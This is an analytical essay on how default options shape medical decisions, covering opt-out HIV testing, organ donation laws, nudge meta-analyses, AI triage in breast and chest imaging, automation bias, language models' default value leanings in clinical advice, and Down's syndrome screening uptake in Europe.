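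Among the 4,800 patients who were not offered money, 38.0% took the test when they had to request it (opt-in), 51.3% when they were asked to choose, and 65.9% when they would be tested unless they declined (opt-out). Changing the wording from opt-in to opt-out raised acceptance by 28 percentage points. Offering $10 with the opt-in wording raised it by 18 points. Even with both the $10 and the opt-out wording, about a quarter of patients refused.

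These figures suggest that patients fall into three groups. About 38% wanted the test enough to ask for it, and about 34% objected enough to refuse it. For the other 28%, the hospital's wording decided whether they had a test. (This assumes that nobody would ask for a test but refuse the same test when it was the default.)

Changing a hospital's policy may have much less effect than changing the wording in a trial. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction* (White, Scribner and colleagues, 2012) studied an emergency department in Oakland, California, that switched from opt-in to opt-out HIV screening. The share of all patients screened hardly changed, from 17.4% to 17.5%. This may be because a default can only affect patients whom staff approach. *HIV Testing Uptake According to Opt-In, Opt-Out or Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, a review of 150 studies, also found a small gap, with average uptake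 of 64.3% for opt-out testing and 59.8% for opt-in. But those averages come from different clinics in different countries, so they show the effect of the wording less reliably than a randomised trial would.

### Why people stay with the default

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for why people tend to stick with a default. The first is effort. When a hospital tests for HIV by default, a patient has to speak up to refuse, and making up her mind about the test may be unpleasant. The second is implied endorsement. She assumes the hospital made testing the default because it thinks patients should have the test. The third is a shifted reference point. If she starts from the idea that she is having the test, refusing it feels like giving something up, and people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

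*Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment in which 161 people were asked to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Participants could change their status with one click, so the work of filling in forms cannot explain the gap.

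Mental effort might still explain part of the default's advantage. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that the default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. This fits the idea that a default matters most to people who have not thought much about the question.

The main evidence for implied endorsement comes from *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006). Participants who were more willing to donate their own organs were more likely to think that others should donate, and more likely to choose donation as the default. A default can therefore indicate what the person who set it believes.

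They then tested whether other people use this clue. Participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen for organ donation. When the default was to donate, they were more likely to infer that the policymaker was willing to donate and thought others should. They drew similar inferences about an employer that enrolled its staff in a retirement plan by default. McKenzie and his colleagues concluded that default effects occur partly because people take the default as the recommended course of action.

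*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three of these studies with 602 Americans and got the same results. It also added a version with no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes, and they saw not enrolling people by default as closer to having no default than enrolling them by default was. A hospital that switches to opt-out testing therefore probably sends a clearer message than one that leaves testing on request.

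People can see a default as a recommendation and still not follow it. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, which suggests that following the recommendation depends partly on trust. As evidence that defaults serve as reference points, they cite a study in which people found a policy more attractive when researchers had arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. But some participants may have taken the label as a sign that the policy had worked.

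Jachimowicz and colleagues also compared the three explanations across many published experiments. Two trained coders rated how far each experiment's design was likely to involve effort, endorsement and a shifted reference point. Experiments rated higher for endorsement or the reference point had larger effects, but ratings for effort made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the coders had to guess what participants were thinking and few of the experiments made opting out hard. Governments sometimes make it hard. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

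### How large is the effect?

In the same paper, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For simple yes-or-no choices, the opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points, close to the difference in the HIV trial. But results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired.

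An average like this can be too high if journals prefer to publish studies that find large effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. They warned that such checks are less reliable when results vary so much.

In 2022 a larger dispute broke out over nudges, the group of interventions that includes defaults. Mertens and colleagues had pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and put the corrected average at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues used a different correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and got approximately zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect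 of Nudging?* (2026).

The evidence for defaults is stronger than for most nudges, though still unsettled. Maier and colleagues class defaults as "structure" interventions, whose average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction for publication bias, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, they stress that finding no evidence for nudges overall is different from finding evidence against them.

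Trials run by governments avoid most publication bias because researchers can obtain the results of every trial. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by the economists DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American nudge units. Those units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, so the lower figure provides little evidence about defaults.

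Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages across such different studies are meaningless, with or without a correction. That seems right for a hospital choosing how to offer a test. The HIV trial is a much better guide than the average effect of nudges, though it covered only one test in one emergency department. Its 28-point difference had a standard error of under two points, so chance cannot explain it.

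### Registering donors and obtaining organs

The best-known evidence for the power of defaults comes from organ donation in Europe. Johnson and Goldstein compared the share of people in each country whom the law treated as willing donors. The share ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands among four countries where people had to opt in, and from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria among seven where they had to opt out.

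Much of the gap between these percentages comes from how each country counts people who never made a choice. An Austrian who has never thought about organ donation counts as a donor, but a Dane who hasn't does not. In practice, doctors also usually consult the family, who may refuse. When Johnson and Goldstein compared actual donations from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for other differences between countries, opt-out defaults were associated with 16.4 donors per million people, versus 14.1 under opt-in. That difference of about 16% is far smaller than the gap in registrations. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital systems that obtain and transplant organs.

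Countries that change their law provide a better test, because researchers can compare each one with its own past. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people, or 7%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. In the team's surveys, people under an opt-out policy were more likely to believe there were already enough organs, which may have made them less willing to give one of their own. However, three of the six switches came in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic disrupted transplants. The effect on deceased donors also varied, from a clear rise in Wales to a clear fall in England.

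*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) shows how families can weaken a default. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation when staff asked them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. According to an official evaluation, the new opt-out law was unlikely to be the cause, and public opinion of the NHS also worsened over this period. But in both England and the Netherlands, families refused in more than half of cases where the dead person's consent was presumed only from silence, apparently because they did not regard silence as a decision.

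### Defaults in clinicians' order forms

Hospitals can also set defaults for doctors. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2024, Katherine Courtright, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested a new default at 11 American hospitals, for older patients with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. Doctors normally had to order a visit from the palliative care team, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness. Under the new default, the electronic ordering system placed the order and a doctor could cancel it. The hospitals made the change one after another, in random order.

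Among about 24,000 patients who stayed at least three days, the default raised the share who saw the team from 16.6% to 43.9%. It changed what doctors did but did not shorten hospital stays, which was the trial's aim.

Other interventions aimed at doctors have had mixed results. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of nudges to get clinicians to talk with patients about their treatment goals. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of a conversation, but the likely result in a new hospital ranged from a large fall in the odds to a 47-fold increase.

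### Is every default a value choice?

Many writers argue that nobody can set a default neutrally. The simplest version of the argument is that some default is unavoidable and changes what people do, so whoever sets it is accountable for the result.

Active choice, in which staff ask each patient to decide, reduces the number of people whom a default affects, but a default is still needed because some people will not answer. The Dutch government wrote to all adults asking them to register a decision about organ donation, and recorded those who did not reply as having "no objection". By January 2026 they made up 24% of the population on the register. When Virginia required people to choose, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Active choice also makes everyone face a question that some would prefer to avoid.

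Defaults change behaviour on average, but not in every case. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have less effect on people with strong preferences, though the studies they pooled did not measure this. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that nudges work mainly when people already wanted the option. In the HIV trial, patients at higher risk of infection were more likely to accept a test and responded less to the wording and the money. A woman with firm views about ending a pregnancy may be much harder to influence than an emergency patient who has never thought about an HIV test. If a default changes nobody's decision, the person who set it bears little responsibility for those decisions.

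A person who sets a default without foreseeing its effect may not be answerable for that effect. Margaret Neale and her colleagues at Stanford found that people often fail to see how useful defaults are. In their experiments, one participant could set a default to influence another, but many did not take advantage of it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). A hospital manager may therefore copy an old form without realising that it affects what patients choose. That is a reasonable excuse for her, but not for a manager who has seen the results of a trial. Patients also share some of the responsibility if they knew about the default and could easily have refused it.

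The argument therefore holds in a limited form. Whoever sets a default is responsible for the effects they could have foreseen on the people whose choices it changes. In the HIV trial, those people were the 28% whose testing depended on the wording.

The hospital probably can't avoid a value judgement by giving the patients whom the default moves whatever most of them want, because they appear to be almost evenly split. Moving from opt-in to active choice added 13.3 percentage points to test acceptance, and moving from active choice to opt-out added another 14.6. If patients' answers to a direct question reflect what they want, roughly 48% of these patients want a test and 52% do not.

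With such an even split, the better default depends on whether it is worse to leave out someone who wants a test or to test someone who does not. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold rule involves the same trade-off. If missing a wanted test is twice as bad as doing an unwanted one, testing should be the default whenever more than a third of these patients want it. If the unwanted test is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds. The 48% comes from the trial, but the trial cannot establish how much worse one mistake is than the other.

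### The defence from freedom of choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for defaults in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Someone has to arrange people's options, they argue, so the arrangement should leave people better off by their own standards and free to choose something else. They define a nudge as something that changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" and is easy and cheap to avoid. An HIV test that a patient can refuse with one word meets this definition, but an organ donation law that requires a notarised statement to opt out probably does not.

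For organ donation, Thaler and Sunstein would rather make people choose than presume consent, according to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, and they suspected that this could produce as many registrations. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment gives this some support, since 79% agreed to donate without a default and 82% with an opt-out default.

Critics reply that the freedom to refuse is not enough for autonomy. A patient may have a test without ever considering whether she wants it, because the hospital took advantage of her reluctance to speak up. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, collects several versions of this objection. Some critics say nudges bypass people's reasoning, and others that they impose the government's values or are too hidden to challenge. On some accounts, informed consent in medicine also requires doctors to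 give patients the facts without steering them at all.

Dung argues that having only small effects would not make defaults easier to defend against concerns about autonomy, because a weak nudge also does less good, while many of the objections to it remain just as strong. A hidden default that influences 2% of patients brings far less benefit than one that influences 28%, but it is just as hidden. This argument is convincing for secrecy, but less so for the complaint that a default overrides what people want, since a weaker default overrides fewer people's wishes.

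How serious the objection is also depends on why the default works. If a patient accepts a test because she takes the default as the hospital's advice, she is responding to a reason, much as she would if a doctor had recommended it. But the hospital should then be willing to give that advice openly and explain it. If she accepts because refusing is awkward, she learns nothing useful from the default about whether she needs the test.

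*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that disclosing a nudge does not make people less susceptible to it, so telling people about a default may do little to weaken its effect. A hospital could tell patients that it tests everyone who does not object, explain why, and mention that about a third of patients say no.

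## Defaults in medical AI

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Many countries are short of radiologists, so there is a good case for using a second reader only where one is likely to help. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a program that makes this choice. Under the trial's rule, a woman got a second reader only if the program gave her mammogram a high enough score.

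### One reader or two

The trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Half had the usual double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The radiologists could see the score. For examinations that scored 8 or higher, the program could also mark suspicious spots on the image.

Two groups set the threshold for a second reading. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score from 1 to 10. The researchers who designed the Swedish trial decided that only a 10 would lead to a second reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. A score of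 10 is a rank, not a probability of cancer, so it depends on whose mammograms the manufacturer used for calibration. In the trial, 7.2% of women scored 10, fewer than the intended tenth.

An early analysis shows how many cancers radiologists found at each level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |
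| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

A cut at 8 would still have saved more than three quarters of second readings, although the steep rise in the rate at 10 makes 10 look like the natural cut. Choosing between them means deciding how many extra readings to accept to find one more cancer. Pauker and Kassirer's rule makes this kind of trade-off explicit.

The researchers did quantify one trade-off, between radiologists' workload and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings. The trial would count as a success if AI led to at most 20% more interval cancers, a margin the team chose with workload in mind. On the trial's eventual figures, a 20% rise would have meant one more interval cancer for roughly every 2,800 women, in exchange for about 2,600 fewer readings. Those readings would take a radiologist about 52 hours at 50 an hour, the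 pace Lång and colleagues assume. The margin doesn't purely reflect how the team weighed cancers against workload, though, because a stricter one would have required a larger trial.

The final results, published in January 2026, met the required margin. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for the difference runs from a 35% fall with AI to an 18% rise, so the trial rules out a 20% rise but does not establish a fall. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, had already reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 338 cancers in that group, compared with 262 in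 the other, and had only seven more false positives.

This is strong evidence for one rule in one Swedish programme, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It does not show how much of the gain came from the cut, because the marks on the images may have produced most of it.

A score threshold can also have a different effect after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study using Norwegian screening data, found that an older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that installs an update but keeps the same threshold may therefore change which women get a second reader.

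Other programmes attach a different default to a high score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every examination. Any examination the AI scored above a preset level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A mistaken high score there leads to an unnecessary discussion, whereas a mistaken low score in MASAI removes a reader who might have seen the cancer.

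The trial itself used an opt-out default. The invitation letter described the study, and women who did not want to take part had to say so at their appointment. Only 172 of 106,106 (0.2%) did, compared with about a third of patients given the opt-out wording in the HIV trial. Most women were probably content to take part, since they had come for a mammogram anyway, but some may not have read the letter's description of the study.

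### Scans that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist, in 32 countries.

One common measure of such software is its negative predictive value, the share of its "normal" results that are correct. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reports a study in which AI rated 58.2% of digital mammograms as low risk with a negative predictive value of about 99.8%, close to that of radiologists. But in the standard arm of MASAI, fewer than 7 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next one, so a program that labeled every mammogram normal would have had a negative predictive value of about 99.3%.

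The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that it looks for 75 abnormalities, such as tuberculosis and fluid in the lungs. If it finds none, it writes the report, and otherwise it passes the image to a radiologist. An X-ray therefore counts as "normal" when the program finds nothing on its list, so an unlisted abnormality could be missed unless it resembled a listed one.

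Oxipit gives a second definition in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, where a normal X-ray is one "of normal appearance to any given radiologist". This standard depends on agreement between professionals. The same page then claims that the program must be sure "that the patient is healthy without any doubt". No chest X-ray can establish that, since someone with asthma or a blood clot in the lung can have a clear one. Oxipit goes from describing an image that looks ordinary to describing a person who is well, much like the arguments about "normal" that go from what is common to what functions properly.

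The labels used to test such programs also depend on judgement. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports. A language-processing tool sorted the reports and classed 37,048 as normal, so each X-ray's label depended on both what the clinician wrote and how the tool classified it.

Radiologists don't write down everything they see. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared an AI program's findings with the reports on 25,104 X-rays and found discrepancies in 5,289. An outside radiologist judged that only 47 of those X-rays had clinically relevant findings missing from the report. The rest were either mistakes by the program or findings that did not matter, including some that the original radiologist had covered with a phrase such as "known extensive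 disease". A program that learns from reports will therefore learn which findings radiologists consider not worth mentioning. Leaving those findings out is usually sensible, but it depends on why the patient came. An old rib fracture, for example, is irrelevant to a cough but important if a doctor suspects abuse.

Hospitals can look for such gaps before they rely on the software. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a "silent trial" at five NHS hospital sites, in which Annalise's software sorted images without affecting anyone's care. Oxipit also starts by running a hospital's past X-rays through ChestLink, and estimates that the program could then handle 15–40% of daily reports. This estimate of saved work does not show whether the reports used as the standard left out anything important.

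Software for fetal ultrasound has a similar problem. A fetus with Edwards' syndrome may not closely resemble either the cases or the controls in the Down's syndrome model that Zhang and colleagues built, but its score will still fall on one side of the cutoff. The choice of what to flag can also have side effects. Heart defects are so common in Down's syndrome that a program that checked only the heart would pick out many affected fetuses. Parents who had declined screening for the syndrome could then face that diagnosis anyway.

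Some products draft the report and leave the final version to a radiologist. In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up review and does not authorise sales. A draft is a default too, because a radiologist who disagrees has to change the text, while one who is tired or rushed can sign it as it is.

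### How clinicians respond to a default answer

People who work with automated advice sometimes follow it when it is wrong, which researchers call *automation bias*. In MASAI, Lång and colleagues expected the AI's scores to influence radiologists and aimed "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores and common among high scores should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in the first group and look harder in the second.

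For the top 1% of scores, the trial made recall the default. Radiologists were to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. But Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the early analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer. The radiologists did not follow the program blindly, and the false-positive rate barely changed. But Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow if studies keep showing that it is safe.

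One possible remedy for automation bias is to hide the program's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, tested this on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. They then decided which of three treatments to give.

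Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI, which gave a separate prediction for each possible cause. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the program hid its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the decisions for which the program had a prediction to hide.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
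|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought false positives back to the level without AI, but false negatives stayed about 11 percentage points higher. Withholding a bad prediction was still better than showing it, because it prevented many needless treatments while clinicians missed about as many necessary ones as when it was shown. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or that the predictions still on the screen made the other causes easier to think of. If so, the missing prediction acted as a default answer of "no treatment".

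All the clinicians in the second group had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message, so a line of explanation is probably not enough. Experience with decision-support tools may help. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose what to hide, so a real program would choose less accurately. But clinicians may also take less care in an online survey than they would with a patient in front of them.

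### One boy, several answers

A language model's default is whatever it recommends when nobody has specified whose interests or preferences to put first, so a hospital cannot look it up as a single cutoff. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile. His growth hormone peaks at 8 in a stimulation test, which is low by the United States cutoff of 10 but normal by the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. He has no known genetic cause, and his bones are not maturing late. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections for perhaps 2 cm of extra height, or none.

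The team gave the case to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked it to respond to the same test results as the boy's doctor, his insurance company and his parents in turn. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended treatment when acting as a specialist in children's hormones. When acting as an insurance representative, it gave scientific reasons for refusing care.

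Someone who asks for an insurer's argument should get one, and Yu and colleagues call it desirable that users can adjust a model in this way. The danger is that the reader may not know the model was given a role. Companies that build products on language models often give them instructions that users cannot see, so parents could receive an insurer's case against treatment and mistake it for neutral medical advice.

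Even when a model is given no role, its recommendation reflects its training. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI shaped InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with the help of only about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. Nobody can trace how such rankings affect advice about growth hormone. Even a slight leaning could matter a great deal if insurers used the model widely. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the paper, told a conference that approving 3% fewer treatments across a health system could redirect billions of dollars.

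### The same answer ten times

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measures these leanings with a test called VALUEPRISM. The test has 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Language models drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. The team gave each dilemma to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians, once each.

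Disagreement was measured by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so these models gave ten identical answers in at least half of the cases. For the physicians the median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others.

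The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one physician than single answers from 25, and nobody asked a physician the same question twice. Still, if physicians split 18 to 7, a patient who seeks a second opinion has a reasonable chance of hearing the other view. But a patient who asks the same model again will probably hear the same view, and so will everyone else who brings it that problem. Disagreement between doctors alerts patients that there is a choice to make, though it is not good in itself, since treatment should not depend on who is on duty.

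Chandak and colleagues also estimated which values explained the choices. They labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted this equation for each model and physician:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

Here *p* is how often the decision-maker picks the first option, each Δ is the difference between the two options' labels on one value, and each *w* is the weight the decision-maker appears to give that value. A decision-maker with a large *w*_A tends to follow the patient's wishes even when doing so is somewhat worse on the other values.

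Most models fell within the physicians' range, meaning their weights were no further from the physicians' average than those of individual physicians. This is reassuring but is a weak test, because it shows only that a model resembles some doctor on a panel of 25. The labels are also uncertain, since any two of the other physicians who relabelled the options agreed only 59% of the time, although most disagreements were about whether a value was involved rather than its direction.

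### When the patient states no preference

The VALUEPRISM cases include what the patient or a representative wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) also tested what models advise when they know nothing about the patient's wishes, and called this their *default value orientation*. The study used two cases, a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Four models received each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 stated preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

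| Model | Default aggressiveness | Sensitivity index | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The sensitivity index is the average change in the rating after a patient's statement, divided by 4, the largest possible change. Ratings therefore moved by about 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the maximum. The paper's text gives this as 3% to 7%, which contradicts the index. Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that included them, so such a report is poor evidence that the advice changed.

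Basu hopes results like these could be used in labels that disclose a model's values, but the study is only a pilot. Each default is the average of two answers, so GPT-5.2's 3.5 comes from a 4 in cardiology and a 3 in oncology. Because the models rated themselves, two models could have given the same advice and scored it differently. No clinician established how much the advice should have changed, and a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests however much he dislikes side effects.

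Changing the instructions helped little. When Basu had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering, its answers became slightly less sensitive to those values. Having it score each treatment against the values raised the share of changes in the expected direction from four in eight to five in eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither of Basu's cases involved pregnancy, and GPT-5.2's default differed by a full point between the two specialties, so these scores don't indicate what a chatbot would tell a woman whose fetus has Down's syndrome. But the method would suit that question well. A researcher could describe the diagnosis without stating a preference, then ask again on behalf of a woman who wants to continue the pregnancy and another who wants to end it. The first answer would show whether the model raises termination unprompted, and how much space it gives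 to heart surgery compared with school and friendships. Many women who have just received the diagnosis have not yet decided what they want, so they would be most likely to get the default answer.

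## Screening uptake and termination rates

Several European countries have recorded for decades how many pregnant women accept screening and what they do after a diagnosis. People arguing about Down's syndrome often quote a single percentage from these records without saying which of four measures it is. Uptake is the share of women offered a screening test who take it. Acceptance of invasive testing is the share of women with a higher-chance result who go on to amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling. The termination rate after diagnosis is the share of confirmed diagnoses that end in a termination. The fall in births is the percentage by which testing reduces the number of children born with the condition.

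The first three, together with the test's detection rate, determine the fourth. Suppose a country has 1,000 pregnancies with Down's syndrome in a year. Its test detects 90% of cases, 83% of women with a higher-chance result accept an invasive test, and 95% of women who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. The columns of the table differ only in screening uptake.

| | 90% uptake | 30% uptake |
|---|---|---|
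| Affected pregnancies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screened | 900 | 300 |
| Flagged by the test | 810 | 270 |
| Confirmed by an invasive test | 672 | 224 |
| Ended | 639 | 213 |

Affected births fall by about 64% in the country with high screening uptake and about 21% in the country with low uptake, though the termination rate after diagnosis is 95% in both. That rate excludes undiagnosed pregnancies, so applying it to all affected pregnancies greatly overstates how many are terminated, especially in the low-uptake country.

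Terminations also outnumber the births they prevent. Ekelund, Jørgensen and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of a new national screening policy for Down's syndrome in Denmark*, use an estimate that about a quarter of affected pregnancies end in miscarriage or stillbirth between week 14 and term. The 639 terminations would therefore prevent about 480 births. The fall in births is still 64%, because the same losses would have reduced the number of births without any testing from 1,000 to about 750.

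A better test would make less difference than higher uptake. If the test in the first column detected every case, the reduction in births would increase from 64% to 71%. An AI system could exceed 71% only if it changed how many women accept screening, accept an invasive test or end the pregnancy.

### Denmark after 2004

Until 2004, Danish guidelines offered an invasive diagnostic test to women aged 35 or over and to some others at higher risk. In September of that year the health authorities recommended offering every pregnant woman information about screening and, if she wanted it, the combined test. Ekelund and colleagues counted 55 to 65 births of children with Down's syndrome a year from 2000 to 2004, then 31 in 2005 and 32 in 2006, among about 65,000 births a year. Invasive procedures fell by more than half, from 7,524 in 2000 to 3,510 in 2006.

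The halving of births is relative to the old programme. From the mothers' ages, Ekelund and colleagues calculated that about 132 affected children would have been born in 2005 without prenatal testing, and the actual number was about three quarters lower. The same calculation gives 121 for 2000, so the old age rule had already cut births roughly in half. Denmark changed the test at the same time as it widened the offer, so its figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

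Danish hospitals calculated each woman's risk with standard software that applied fixed formulas. Neither this programme nor the other national programmes described here used AI, so their records don't measure AI's effect on uptake or termination.

*Parental Decisions about Prenatal Screening and Diagnosis among Infants with Trisomy 21* (Miltoft, Wulff and colleagues, 2017) reports that 91.6% of women had the combined test in 2009–2012, when the Danish programme was well established. Of the 9,704 women with a risk result of 1 in 300 or higher, 82.8% chose an invasive test. Women ended 454 of 552 affected pregnancies, or 82.2%.

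That last percentage probably understates the termination rate after diagnosis, because the 552 is likely to include pregnancies that nobody had diagnosed. Of the 102 children with Down's syndrome born alive in those four years, about 49 were born after a falsely reassuring result and 31 to women with no screening result. The screening test had flagged the other 22, and some of their mothers had declined the invasive test. Even if all 22 mothers had known the diagnosis, the termination rate after diagnosis would have been about 95%.

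The number of births is also a poor measure of how many parents chose to continue, because nearly half of the Danish children were born to women who had received a lower-chance test result.

### Why uptake differed between three countries

In the early 2010s, uptake of Down's syndrome screening was under 30% in the Netherlands, 74% in England and over 90% in Denmark. In *Explaining variation in Down's syndrome screening uptake*, Crombag, Vellinga and colleagues (2014) compared official documents from the three countries and interviewed 15 experts. They doubted that differences in women's values alone could explain the gap. Average uptake had been about 80% in trial projects in the United States and Europe, including one in the Netherlands, before national programmes began.

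Crombag and colleagues point to two features of the Dutch offer. Women under 36 with no known extra risk paid about €160, while screening was free in England and Denmark. Dutch midwives also had to ask women whether they wanted to hear about screening before describing it, to respect their "right not to know". Danish law recognises the same right, but staff seemed to apply it less strictly. The fee may also have suggested to women that the test was not routine, because the rest of Dutch pregnancy care was free.

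All three countries required women to opt in, and Danish women had to book the test online or by telephone. Yet one Danish expert thought "in practice terms, it is probably an opt-out", because women knew their sisters and colleagues had taken it. Another said some women would assume the government recommended any test it offered. Participants in experiments on organ donation drew the same inference.

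This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. One said that uptake had risen by 50% in a Dutch region that made the test free for everyone, while another cited preliminary research in which cost made little difference. It also doesn't explain the gap between England and Denmark, which both offered free screening. Religion doesn't explain the pattern either, at least as measured by affiliation, which was lowest in the Netherlands. Denmark had the highest uptake despite having the earliest limit for abortion on request (12 weeks).

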